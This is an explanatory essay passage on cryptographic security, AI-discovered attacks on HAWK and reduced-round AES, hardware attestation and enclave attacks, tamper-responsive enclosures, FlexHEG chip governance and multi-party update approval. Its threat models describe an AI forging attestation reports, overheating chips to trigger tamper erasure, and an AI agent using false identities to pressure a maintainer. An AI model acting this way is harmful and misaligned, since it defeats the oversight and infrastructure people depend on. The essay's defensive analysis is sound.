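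The key for a one-time pad has to be random, as long as the message and never reused, and both sides need a copy beforehand. The pad also doesn't stop tampering, since an attacker who changes the ciphertext from 2 to 3 raises the decrypted message by one. A one-time authentication tag protects against this. Suppose the sender and receiver share two secret random numbers, a and b, below the prime number 101. The tag for command m is the remainder when a × m + b is divided by 101. If a = 7 and b = 20, command 3 gets the tag 41. To forge a tag for command 4, an attacker has to add a to 41, but can't learn anything about a from the tag 41. The forgery has a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding, and the owner can make that chance as small as needed by choosing a larger prime.

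Secret sharing works in a similar way. Suppose three directors of a waterworks should be able to recover a key, but only if at least two of them agree. The key is 7. A computer picks a random number, say 4, and gives the directors the values of 7 + 4x for x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The first two directors can subtract 11 from 15 to get 4, then subtract 4 from 11 to get 7. One director alone has a single point, and a line through that point could start from any key. (Real systems again keep only remainders after dividing by a prime.)

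Most cryptography can't work like this, because two computers that have never communicated have no shared secret to start from. Cryptographers often prove a reduction instead, which shows that any way of breaking the scheme would also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. Many newer schemes use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

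A reduction can guarantee less security than the hardness of the underlying problem suggests. Suppose solving the problem takes 2^128 steps, and the proof turns any attack into a solution that takes 2^40 times as long as the attack. The theorem then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^88 steps. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) points out that the documentation for Kyber, the lattice scheme behind the American standard ML-KEM, describes a "non-tight" reduction of this sort.

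Nobody has proved that the problems themselves are hard either. People believe they are because experts have tried publicly for years to solve them and failed. AES, the most widely used cipher for data once both sides share a key, has no reduction to a famous problem, and people trust it because it has survived public attack since 2001. So the assurance a reduction gives also depends on a record of failed attacks, which, like OpenBSD's good record, is evidence only about the attackers who have tried so far.

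### Shortcuts matter more than speed

Suppose an attacker can test 10^20 keys a second, a hundred times as many as a billion computers each trying a billion. The time for an attack depends on how many steps the best method needs:

| Steps | Time at 10^20 steps a second |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | About 10^11 years |
| 2^96 | About 25 years |
| 2^64 | About 0.2 seconds |

An AI's mathematical ability is more dangerous to cryptography than its speed. An attacker who can only guess keys has to go through 2^128 of them, however clever it is, and computers a million times faster would still need about 100,000 years. But a new method that halved the exponent, to 2^64, would let the attacker find the key before anyone noticed.

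Wang and colleagues overlook this when they write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could only try every key. They calculate that if 8 billion people each contributed a 128-core processor, finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10^47 years. But two of the three signature methods they list, Ed25519 and ECDSA, normally use 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, and the best attack mathematicians have found on those takes about 2^128 steps, rather than the roughly 2^256 needed to try every key. The third method, RSA, relies on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a huge number. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could break all three, though nobody has built one yet.

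### The attacks on HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two shortcuts that Claude Mythos Preview found. The model had already found coding errors in major cryptographic libraries, but these results concerned the algorithms themselves.

| | HAWK | AES-128, cut from ten rounds to seven |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | From 2^64 to 2^38 steps for the smallest version | 200 to 800 times faster |
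| Time to find | About 60 hours | About a week |
| Cost of running the model | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| Human role | One researcher, not a lattice expert, managed the project | One researcher built the software around the model and urged it on |
| Confirmation | Working code recovers keys | Two researchers spent nearly a month checking the argument |
| Not affected | Other lattice schemes and other NIST candidates | Full AES |

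HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry, though one copy of the model rejected the idea as infeasible before a second copy made it work.

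The attack roughly halves HAWK's security exponent. The larger versions are still impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attractions were its small size and speed. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, they withdrew HAWK from NIST's process about 17 hours after the public announcement.

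AES encrypts data by repeating the same operation, called a round, ten times in the 128-bit version. Researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. The best attacks on seven rounds look up values in an enormous table built in advance. One stage used to require trying 256 values. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so that stage no longer requires guessing, but each calculation is slower. The model initially declined to look for such an attack on the grounds that AES was too well studied.

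A speed-up of 200 to 800 times lowers the exponent by only about 8 to 10. The attacker must also get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages with the same key, which at a billion a second would take more than a quadrillion years.

LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, may be a more worrying case for infrastructure. The best earlier attack on a version cut from 24 rounds to 13 needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's attack on the same version needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unaffected, and the company was still working out the attack's exact limits. But many ciphers have had far less expert attention than AES, and some of those in use may have weaknesses that a model could find by searching long enough. Anthropic and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin built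 CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers on which anyone can test a language model's ability to find such weaknesses.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers the HAWK result much more important than the AES speed-up. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, he writes that the HAWK result came from using known tools more thoroughly, which is the kind of work AI does well, and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He isn't sure that the AES speed-up is real, because nobody can run the attack to check. Models are better at producing plausible results than correct ones, so he expects human checking to limit progress except where an attack comes with working code.

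Green also explains why public-key cryptography is more exposed than symmetric ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one secret key. Designers of symmetric ciphers can make them as messy as they like, which leaves little structure for an attacker to exploit. Public-key cryptography needs a problem with enough structure that a secret key makes it easy to solve. People have found only a handful of such problems, and too few experts have studied them to rule out better attacks.

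### The November papers and the undisclosed discoveries

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, written with unreleased Claude models. One describes how a quantum computer could attack the kind of problem behind ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep keys small. Twenty-one cryptographers, including Green, had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess findings like this. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far less computation, though they are also impractical.

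The result matters because enlarging the structured part of these lattices would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether they can make it efficient enough to threaten real systems. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, also stresses that weakening a mathematical assumption is different from breaking a scheme that people use.

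Anthropic tried to make the attack practical and failed. *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the work lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and that the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a proof checker had accepted the proofs, but only AI models had compared the checked statements with the papers.

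CIRG also mentions new attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers. These rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain problems are. The computation they require grows only slightly more slowly than an exponential, but they show that an AI developer can overturn a hardness assumption that many researchers had built on.

Two days after Anthropic's papers came out, American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the systems. In a separate release, the NSA called the discoveries and future quantum computers together a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

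*AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an AFP report of 3 December, describes weeks of speculation among researchers that AI had already broken everyday encryption. Most of the rumours were about RSA, but the published papers don't concern RSA, as *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out. The NSA still suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't upgrade yet, which suggests that the agency doesn't know of a way to break it with ordinary computers. NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

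Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns against confusing the published papers with the secret discoveries. He understands that the experts who know the details have promised not to reveal them, so as of 4 December, the owner of a power grid could not tell whether the grid's algorithms were affected.

### Hedges

Owners can prepare for a broken algorithm without knowing which one will break. The simplest way is to leave a larger security margin. An attack that halves the exponent for a 256-bit AES key still takes 2^128 steps. CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. But a margin works only if the attack remains exponential. If an attack takes n³ steps for a key of n bits, doubling the key length makes it only eight times slower.

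A hybrid scheme combines two algorithms so that an attacker has to break both. Two computers can agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with an elliptic-curve method, then hash the two secrets together to make the key they use. Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, usually in a hybrid of this kind.

As with separately written programs, the two algorithms may not fail independently, because an AI that gets better at mathematics in general threatens both. Choosing algorithms that rely on very different mathematical problems helps. Pairing two structured-lattice schemes would add little, and an elliptic-curve method adds nothing once somebody has a large quantum computer. CIRG therefore calls for NIST to standardise more public-key schemes with different designs, even if they are less efficient.

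Owners also need to be able to replace an algorithm quickly. This is hardest in hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants its users to prioritize firmware signatures and the built-in components that check them, since these may be impossible to change after purchase. Attackers can also target the replacement process. An attacker who can forge the signature on updates can install the replacement algorithm. An attacker may instead make two devices fall back on an old, broken algorithm that both still support. Replacing an algorithm does not protect messages that somebody recorded earlier and can now decrypt.

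For firmware updates, owners can use signatures that depend only on a hash function, such as the NIST standard SLH-DSA. Hash functions, like symmetric ciphers, have less mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit than public-key problems do. These signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long, compared with 64 for Ed25519. The extra size is inconvenient for a busy website but hardly matters for a monthly update.

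Some infrastructure can do without public-key cryptography. Suppose a waterworks has 20 pumping stations. An engineer visits each one and installs a different 256-bit secret key, which the control room also stores. The control room uses the station's key and a hash function to calculate an authentication tag for each command. This wouldn't work for the web, where a million strangers who all wanted to talk to one another would need about 500 billion keys.

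The waterworks could use the one-time tags described above and stop depending on unproved mathematics for its commands. With a prime near 2^128, a forger would have about one chance in 3 × 10^38 per attempt, and each 16-byte command would use up 32 bytes of random numbers. A one-terabyte disk of these numbers would last almost 1,000 years at one command a second. Staff would have to carry a copy of the disk to the station, guard both copies and make sure that neither side ever reused a number. The numbers would also have to be truly random, and a hardware Trojan like the one Becker's team designed could make them predictable without anyone noticing.

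## Hardware that reports what it runs, and who may change the rules

An authentication tag proves that a command came from the control room, but it doesn't show what software the pumping station's computer is running when the command arrives. If an intruder has replaced the pump program, the station could confirm every order and carry out a different one. A malicious program can report whatever the control room expects to see, so the report has to come from the hardware underneath.

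### Measured boot and attestation

In measured boot, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before starting it. The first component, which all later checks rely on, is called the root of trust. It is usually a short program that the manufacturer fixes permanently in a chip. The computer also needs a private key that ordinary software can't read, and a register that no program can set to a value of its choice. A program can only submit a hash h, and the hardware then replaces the register's contents r with H(r, h), the hash of r and h together.

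Suppose that the station's computer starts up:

1. The register contains 0. The root of trust hashes the start-up firmware, submits the result h₁ and starts the firmware. The register now contains r₁ = H(0, h₁).
2. The firmware hashes the kernel, submits h₂ and starts the kernel, so r₂ = H(r₁, h₂).
3. The kernel does the same with the pump program, so r₃ = H(r₂, h₃).
4. The control room sends a random number that it has never used before. The hardware signs this number together with r₃.
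5. The control room checks the signature and the random number. It then compares r₃ with the value it calculated earlier from the approved firmware, kernel and pump program.

The signed statement is called an attestation. The random number stops an intruder from reusing an old one. The firmware submits the kernel's hash before starting it, so a malicious kernel can't hide. To get the register back to the expected value, the kernel would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which is impractical with a good hash function. Only a restart resets the register to 0, and then the root of trust begins measuring again.

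The control room also needs proof that a real chip made the signature, not a program imitating one. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) explains that the manufacturer certifies each chip's signing key with its own master key. The manufacturer is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and so is the chip, because a hardware Trojan could falsify every report.

A signature check at start-up prevents the machine from running unapproved software. Measured boot reports what software the machine loads but doesn't block any of it, so it offers protection only if someone reads the report and decides what to do about it.

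### Accurate reports about bad software

Attestation identifies software but is no evidence of its quality. If the approved pump program has an overflow like the one in the 16-byte name, r₃ will match despite the flaw. The report is useful once somebody discovers the flaw, because the control room can then take the old program's value off its list and stop sending commands to any station that hasn't installed the patch.

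The register also records only what the computer loaded. An attacker who exploits the overflow an hour later changes the program in memory without changing r₃. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a post by an engineer building a product of this kind, recommends a fresh attestation for every important operation, such as each certificate that a server signs. This ties the result to one program, but it might not reveal that somebody had hijacked the program after it started.

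Someone also has to decide which values to expect. A company could publish a clean program for reviewers but give one customer a different program and a matching expected value. Unmitigated Risk describes a defence called a transparency log, a public list in which nobody can secretly add or remove an entry. Several independent witnesses sign the log, so the company can't show different versions of it to different people. Apple publishes every production version of its cloud AI server software in such a log, and an iPhone sends data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry. If the builds are also reproducible, outsiders with the source code can match each entry to code they have read.

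### Attacks on secure enclaves

Attestation is harder when the software's owner doesn't own the machine. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. Cloud companies sell one kind, called confidential virtual machines. The processor usually encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a report of what is running inside. A hospital could rent such a machine and check the report before sending patient records.

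In 2025, researchers defeated these protections with cheap devices that sit between a server's memory and its circuit board. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. A third, TEE.fail, worked on recent Intel and AMD servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. They extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could use it to sign an attestation for any software. They also passed the attestation check for NVIDIA's AI chips while running AI workloads with no protection.

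Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the machine's kernel, which a dishonest operator already has. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't correct the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. In the terms of the earlier security claim, the manufacturers' class A had always excluded anyone who could open the server, but many customers had bought enclaves so that they wouldn't have to trust people with that access.

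A distant AI would need somebody's help to install such a device, but a locked server room isn't complete protection. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan generation of server processors. An AI that took over the software on such a server might be able to forge the server's reports without anyone touching the hardware. Confidential virtual machines also share physical hardware with the host, as Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out, so encryption alone doesn't rule out side channels.

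Sakurai, who works for a company that specialises in this technology, proposes adding proof of who looks after a machine. An organisation signs the unique identifier of each processor in its guarded buildings, and a customer checks that the identifier in the attestation is among them. The check, which took about 5 milliseconds in tests, would stop an attacker from passing off a server in a garage as one in a bank's data centre. But the design puts the bank's guards and technicians back in the trusted computing base, and it explicitly assumes that no attacker can reach the bank's machines.

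Attestation works best for owners who keep physical control of the hardware, such as a waterworks that checks its own stations. A government checking what a rival country's data centre is running is in the worst position, because the rival can open every machine.

### Boxes that erase their keys

One response is to build the machine so that opening it destroys the secrets an intruder wants. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) surveys the methods. A tamper-evident enclosure, such as a box with special seals, shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure responds automatically. Its walls might contain a fine wire mesh, with a circuit that constantly measures the mesh's electrical resistance. If a drill cuts a wire, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the secret keys. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation,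 odd voltages and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the circuit and sensors running if somebody cuts the power.

Another design has no battery and calculates the key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure, so damage to the wall destroys the key. This calculation may take seconds, which would be too slow to stop some attacks without active sensors.

Erasing keys protects data and prevents the chip from signing further attestations, but a thief would still have a working chip. To disable the chip as well, the enclosure could release a stored charge through it or ignite a small amount of material that burns very hot.

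Banks and others have used such enclosures for decades to protect small cryptographic devices. As of April 2025, four products had the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. But Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. AI chips are also harder to enclose because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure has to let air or liquid through to cool the chip without leaving a gap for a probe.

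Every enclosure of this kind gives an attacker a way to disable the system. Someone could stop a waterworks without obtaining its keys, by hitting the box with a hammer so that it erases them. False alarms also disable hardware, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year if each chip had one false alarm every thousand years.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the tamper response entirely separate from the processor that communicates with the outside, so that no message could trigger it. That removes the most direct way for a remote AI to set off the response. However, software usually controls a data centre's cooling, and an AI that took over the cooling might be able to heat the chips until the temperature sensors triggered the response.

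The right response depends on which loss is worse. Destroying a chip may be justified if it prevents the theft of an AI model. A pumping station should keep pumping at a safe fixed rate after it loses its keys, and its staff should be able to install new keys from a copy stored elsewhere.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine attestation and tamper response in the chips that train and run AI models. David Dalrymple devised the concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the reports by Petrie and colleagues. The aim is to let companies and countries prove that they are keeping to an agreement about AI without revealing their models, and optionally to make the hardware enforce it. The main parts are:

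- A tamper-responsive enclosure around the AI chip and its memory.
- A guarantee processor, a small computer with a public design, which sits inside the enclosure and checks the chip's work against a set of rules.
- An interlock, which makes all data entering or leaving the enclosure pass through a point that the guarantee processor monitors.
- Encrypted links, so that guarantee processors on thousands of chips can exchange information that nobody in between can read or alter.
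- A secure way to receive new rules.

Suppose several countries agree that nobody will use more than 10^26 operations to train a model without permission. A company uses 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, so the training run would reach the limit after about 58 days. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations, and together they compute the total. If the run ends on day 40, they sign the statement "below 10^26", which reveals neither the exact total nor anything else about the model. If the run is still going on day 58, they can stop it.

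In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) says what the chips' owner and the authority that sets the rules should each be able to trust the hardware to do. The owner should be confident that nobody can use the hardware to spy on the work or alter it. The authority should be confident that the owner can't run forbidden computations, even with another government's help. Dalrymple wants the owner's protection to hold whatever firmware the authority installs later. He therefore requires the core functions to work when data can only flow into the chip, because a one-way link protects the owner whatever program the chip runs, which promises about today's firmware can't do. He would also have the enclosure produce electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise to drown out accidental signals.

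This requirement conflicts with the design's other aim, because a chip that sends nothing out can obey a rule but can't prove to anyone outside that it did. Even a small report can hide secrets. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of tiny locks throughout an AI chip, so that the chip would stop working without regular authorisation. Each request for authorisation would send out about 10 kilobytes, enough to hide some 300 cryptographic keys. Owners of the most dangerous systems might have to choose between having the chip enforce rules without sending any reports and having a person read each report before it leaves the building.

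FlexHEG is still mostly a design. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype, but it only measures a chip's power use and is far from the full system. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026) described commercial AI chips as having no trustworthy way to monitor their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged that enclaves on AI chips still needed research before governments could rely on them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), however, considers existing enclaves adequate for governing smaller models. IFP, an American think tank, published a proposal for a three-year programme to build a mature prototype for about $30 million.

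The original goal of large-scale use by 2027 now looks unachievable for the most secure version. Petrie and Aarne estimated that new hardware built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier of AI development after a manufacturer starts serious work. Devices added to existing chips could arrive sooner but would be easier to remove.

Cost is another objection. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept about 1% to 2% in extra costs, or about 5% to comply with a regulation. These are targets, and nobody will know the real cost until somebody builds the system. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting the fast links between chips would take about 3% of the chips' computing power, although special circuits might reduce this.

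The surveillance objection is more serious. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that careless designs could help governments spy on citizens and suppress legitimate activity. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". They answer that several rival states would have to approve every rule, and that a version that only verifies claims would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because a government could make it illegal to run a chip that doesn't report.

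The hardware would also fail to detect many harmful uses. A search for security flaws involves the same computation whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. If the system worked as intended, whoever could change its rules could switch off most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### The power to update

Whoever holds the key that signs a system's updates can replace any part that an update can reach. They could swap a formally verified kernel for one with a backdoor, and the new kernel would start normally because its signature is valid. Attestation would report a new value, but the control room would accept it if the manufacturer publishes both the update and the list of expected values. For almost any property, the trusted computing base therefore includes the authority to update, the people who exercise it and the computers they use.

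A manufacturer could avoid this by making the software permanent, as it does with a root of trust. That works for a few hundred lines of code but is a bad idea for a whole system, since even the most thoroughly verified configuration of seL4 needed a security patch in 2026.

The rules for accepting updates need as much scrutiny as the updates themselves. Many devices accept only versions numbered higher than the current one, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. But an attacker who signs a malicious version with the highest possible number could make the device reject every later fix.

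It is harder to decide how quickly new rules should take effect. Dalrymple suggests that FlexHEG chips might receive new rules every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. A thief with the signing keys could then disable data centres around the world just as quickly. A 48-hour delay would give people time to notice a theft but would be too slow for an emergency. One compromise is to let new restrictions take effect at once and delay all other changes, although a malicious restriction could still do a lot of damage in the two days before it could be lifted.

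Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips might stop working unless they receive an update every three months or so. This would keep the chips patched and prevent an owner from ignoring new rules. But if a dispute among the approvers or an attack on their offices blocked updates, every chip could eventually stop working.

### Approval by several people

One precaution is to require k of n people to approve each update. The early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed requiring several signatures. Each approver should have a separate key, and the device should check that enough of them have signed. Splitting one key among the approvers by secret sharing is riskier if they have to reassemble it on a single computer, because an intruder on that computer could take the whole key.

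Suppose there are five approvers, and an attacker has a probability of 0.1 of misleading each one, independently of the others. The chance of misleading at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9%. The factor of 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. Requiring more approvals makes the attack harder but also makes it more likely that too few approvers will be available. If each of them is unreachable 10% of the time, again independently, the choice looks like this:

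| Approvals needed | Attacker misleads enough people | Too few people available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that the approvers' failures are independent. If all five approvers check what they are signing on the same screen, and an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying it, the risk returns to about 10%, however many signatures the device requires. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit this way. Several people had to approve each transfer, but the web page they all used showed them a routine transfer while they signed something else.

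Repeated attempts also raise an AI's chance of success, from 0.9% for one try to nearly 60% for a hundred. Approvers therefore need to investigate a bad request as they would a break-in. Human attackers would also want to avoid such an investigation.

An AI that can persuade the approvers may not need to falsify anything technical. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project, a tactic much like the one that made Jia Tan a maintainer of xz. If there were five approvers, the same agent could pose as a different trusted colleague to each one and claim that the others had agreed.

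Approvers can restore some independence by working separately. Each could rebuild the update from source on a different kind of computer and compare its hash with the one shown on a small device used only for signing. They could confirm the reason for the update in person, or by calling a number they already had. None of this helps if they all ask the same AI model whether the update is safe, because their approvals would again depend on a single source.

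Dalrymple wants a quorum to be able to change who its members are and how many must approve a rule, so that an agreement between a few countries could grow to include more. But an attacker who misleads three of five approvers once could have them sign a rule that only the attacker's key counts from then on. Changing the approvers or the number required should therefore take more signatures and a longer wait than an ordinary update. Dalrymple's design would also allow permanent limits, such as a promise that no future rule will block a certain kind of computation. Such a limit protects owners even from a captured quorum, as long as the update mechanism can't replace the part that enforces it.

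### Limits that no command can change

Some protections have no update key because they contain no software. In a pressure relief valve, for example, a spring holds a disc shut over an opening in a pipe. The valve opens when the force of the water on the disc, which is the water's pressure times the disc's area, exceeds the force of the spring. With an area of 0.001 square metres and a spring force of 600 newtons, it opens at 600,000 pascals, roughly six times atmospheric pressure. An attacker who raises the limit in the pump controller from 60 to 250 does not change the pressure at which the valve opens.

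A mechanical interlock works similarly. The laboratory airlock in the earlier example had a maintenance command that could open both doors at once. If a steel bar connects the doors so that opening either one blocks the other, the command cannot open both, whether or not anyone has found it in the code.

Many modern safety systems are computers, and attackers can reach them. In 2017, intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch that would have blocked changes to their programs, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes. The plant shut down safely when the controllers detected an error, and investigators then found the intrusion.

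Mechanical parts have weaknesses too. A relief valve can rust shut, and it won't prevent overpressure if the pumps deliver water faster than it can release it. An AI could also have the valve's spring tightened by sending a technician a false work order. Such changes should need several people's approval too, but the attacker at least has to get a person to visit each valve separately.

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory has built a design method, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, around limits of this kind. As Steffenson describes it, engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out exactly how the system delivers them, and then make sure no digital command can cause the most catastrophic failures, without trying to disconnect everything.

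At a waterworks, one such failure would be a poisonous dose of chlorine. Suppose the reservoir holds 10 million litres, the water normally contains less than 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, and more than 5 would be unsafe. The engineers could replace a large chlorine tank with one that holds 40 kilograms and has to be refilled by hand. If an intruder emptied the tank into a full reservoir, the chlorine level would rise by only 4 milligrams per litre, to less than 5. This calculation assumes a full reservoir, so the engineers would also have to keep an intruder from draining it first, perhaps by placing the outlet pipe high enough that some water always remains.

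Steffenson argues that redesign is becoming more cost-effective as constant digital defence gets more expensive, but he gives no figures and works for the laboratory that promotes the method. Owners also have reason to resist, because controlling everything remotely is cheap and convenient, and they can't see the money saved by preventing a catastrophe. The approach suits dangers that depend on a quantity such as pressure, speed, temperature or dose. Physical safeguards such as a spring or a small tank can't stop an AI from leaking a private key or persuading an engineer to make a bad decision.

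## Using AI to write verified software

Some safeguards can be mechanical, such as a spring that limits the pressure in a pipe, but controlling who may read a file or which updates a machine accepts requires software. A proof like seL4's is very strong evidence that such software works. Hardly any infrastructure has one, mainly because experts have had to write most of each proof by hand.

### What it would cost to prove Linux

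seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took about 20 person-years, or 2 person-years per thousand lines. Linux has about 40 million lines. At the same rate, a proof for Linux would take

40,000 × 2 = 80,000 person-years.

A thousand specialists would need 80 years. By a 2008 estimate, writing the much smaller Linux of that time took 7,500 person-years.

The true cost could be far higher. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on whether AI could make proofs affordable, combines the few published measurements. Effort seems to grow in proportion to the length of the proof, the proof with the square of the length of the specification, and the specification in proportion to the code. A program of n lines would then take

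20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years,

which comes to 320 million for Linux. If the formula is right, faster proof-writing helps less than one might hope. A budget of 7,500 person-years would cover a program of about 190,000 lines by hand. If AI made the work 100 times faster, the same budget would cover 1.9 million lines, only ten times as many. Linux would need a speed-up of about 43,000.

Both totals are crude, since they extrapolate from one small kernel whose parts depend heavily on one another. If engineers could divide Linux into 4,000 modules of 10,000 lines with clean boundaries, each module would take 20 person-years and the total would fall back to 80,000. No single machine uses all of Linux either, because much of the code is for devices and processors it doesn't have. But neither total includes writing the specification or repairing the proof whenever the code changes.

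New software can be much cheaper to verify if its developers plan for a proof from the start. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* cites a project in which verified code cost roughly twice as much as comparable unverified code. But most infrastructure runs on existing code that wasn't written to be verified.

### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the AI system that writes it doesn't have to be honest. It can also fail most of the time and still be useful. If one attempt in 50 produces a valid proof, the chance of getting at least one from 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. The checker rejects the failures, so nobody has to read them. If the model wrote 200 programs without proofs, somebody would have to work out which ones were right, and could accept a plausible wrong one.

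### Vericoding

In ordinary AI-assisted programming, a person describes a program in English and the model writes it. In vericoding, the person supplies a formal specification, and the model writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how well AI models could do this in three languages:

- Dafny passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver.
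- Verus works in a similar way for programs written in Rust.
- Lean is a language for both programs and proofs, and a small core checks every step.

One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the answer to contain only 0s and 1s and its value to equal the sum of the inputs. The model has to work out how to carry digits and prove that its method always works.

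Each test went like this:

1. The model received the specification, with blanks for the program and the proof.
2. A script searched the model's answer for known ways of cheating, such as an instruction to accept a step without proof.
3. The language's own verifier checked the completed file.
4. If either check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. It had five attempts, or ten for arithmetic on very large numbers.

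| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 2,166 | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, quoted the higher set of figures in a talk in November 2025. Someone with access to only one model would have done noticeably worse. Tegmark also cited a rise from 68% to 96% in one year on the easier task of proving an existing Dafny program correct. But the 68% came from one model and the 96% from several models together. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, still a large improvement.

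The tasks were small, typically solvable in under 100 lines, and longer solutions failed more often. The models usually wrote the program easily but struggled with the proof. They did badly on arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography depends on. In Verus, all nine models together solved only 3 of the 62 such tasks. Still, these results come from 2025 models with a handful of attempts each, and Bursuc and colleagues had not trained the models for these tasks or done much to tune the instructions. The projects of 2026 are better evidence of what AI can now do.

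### Proofs for real programs

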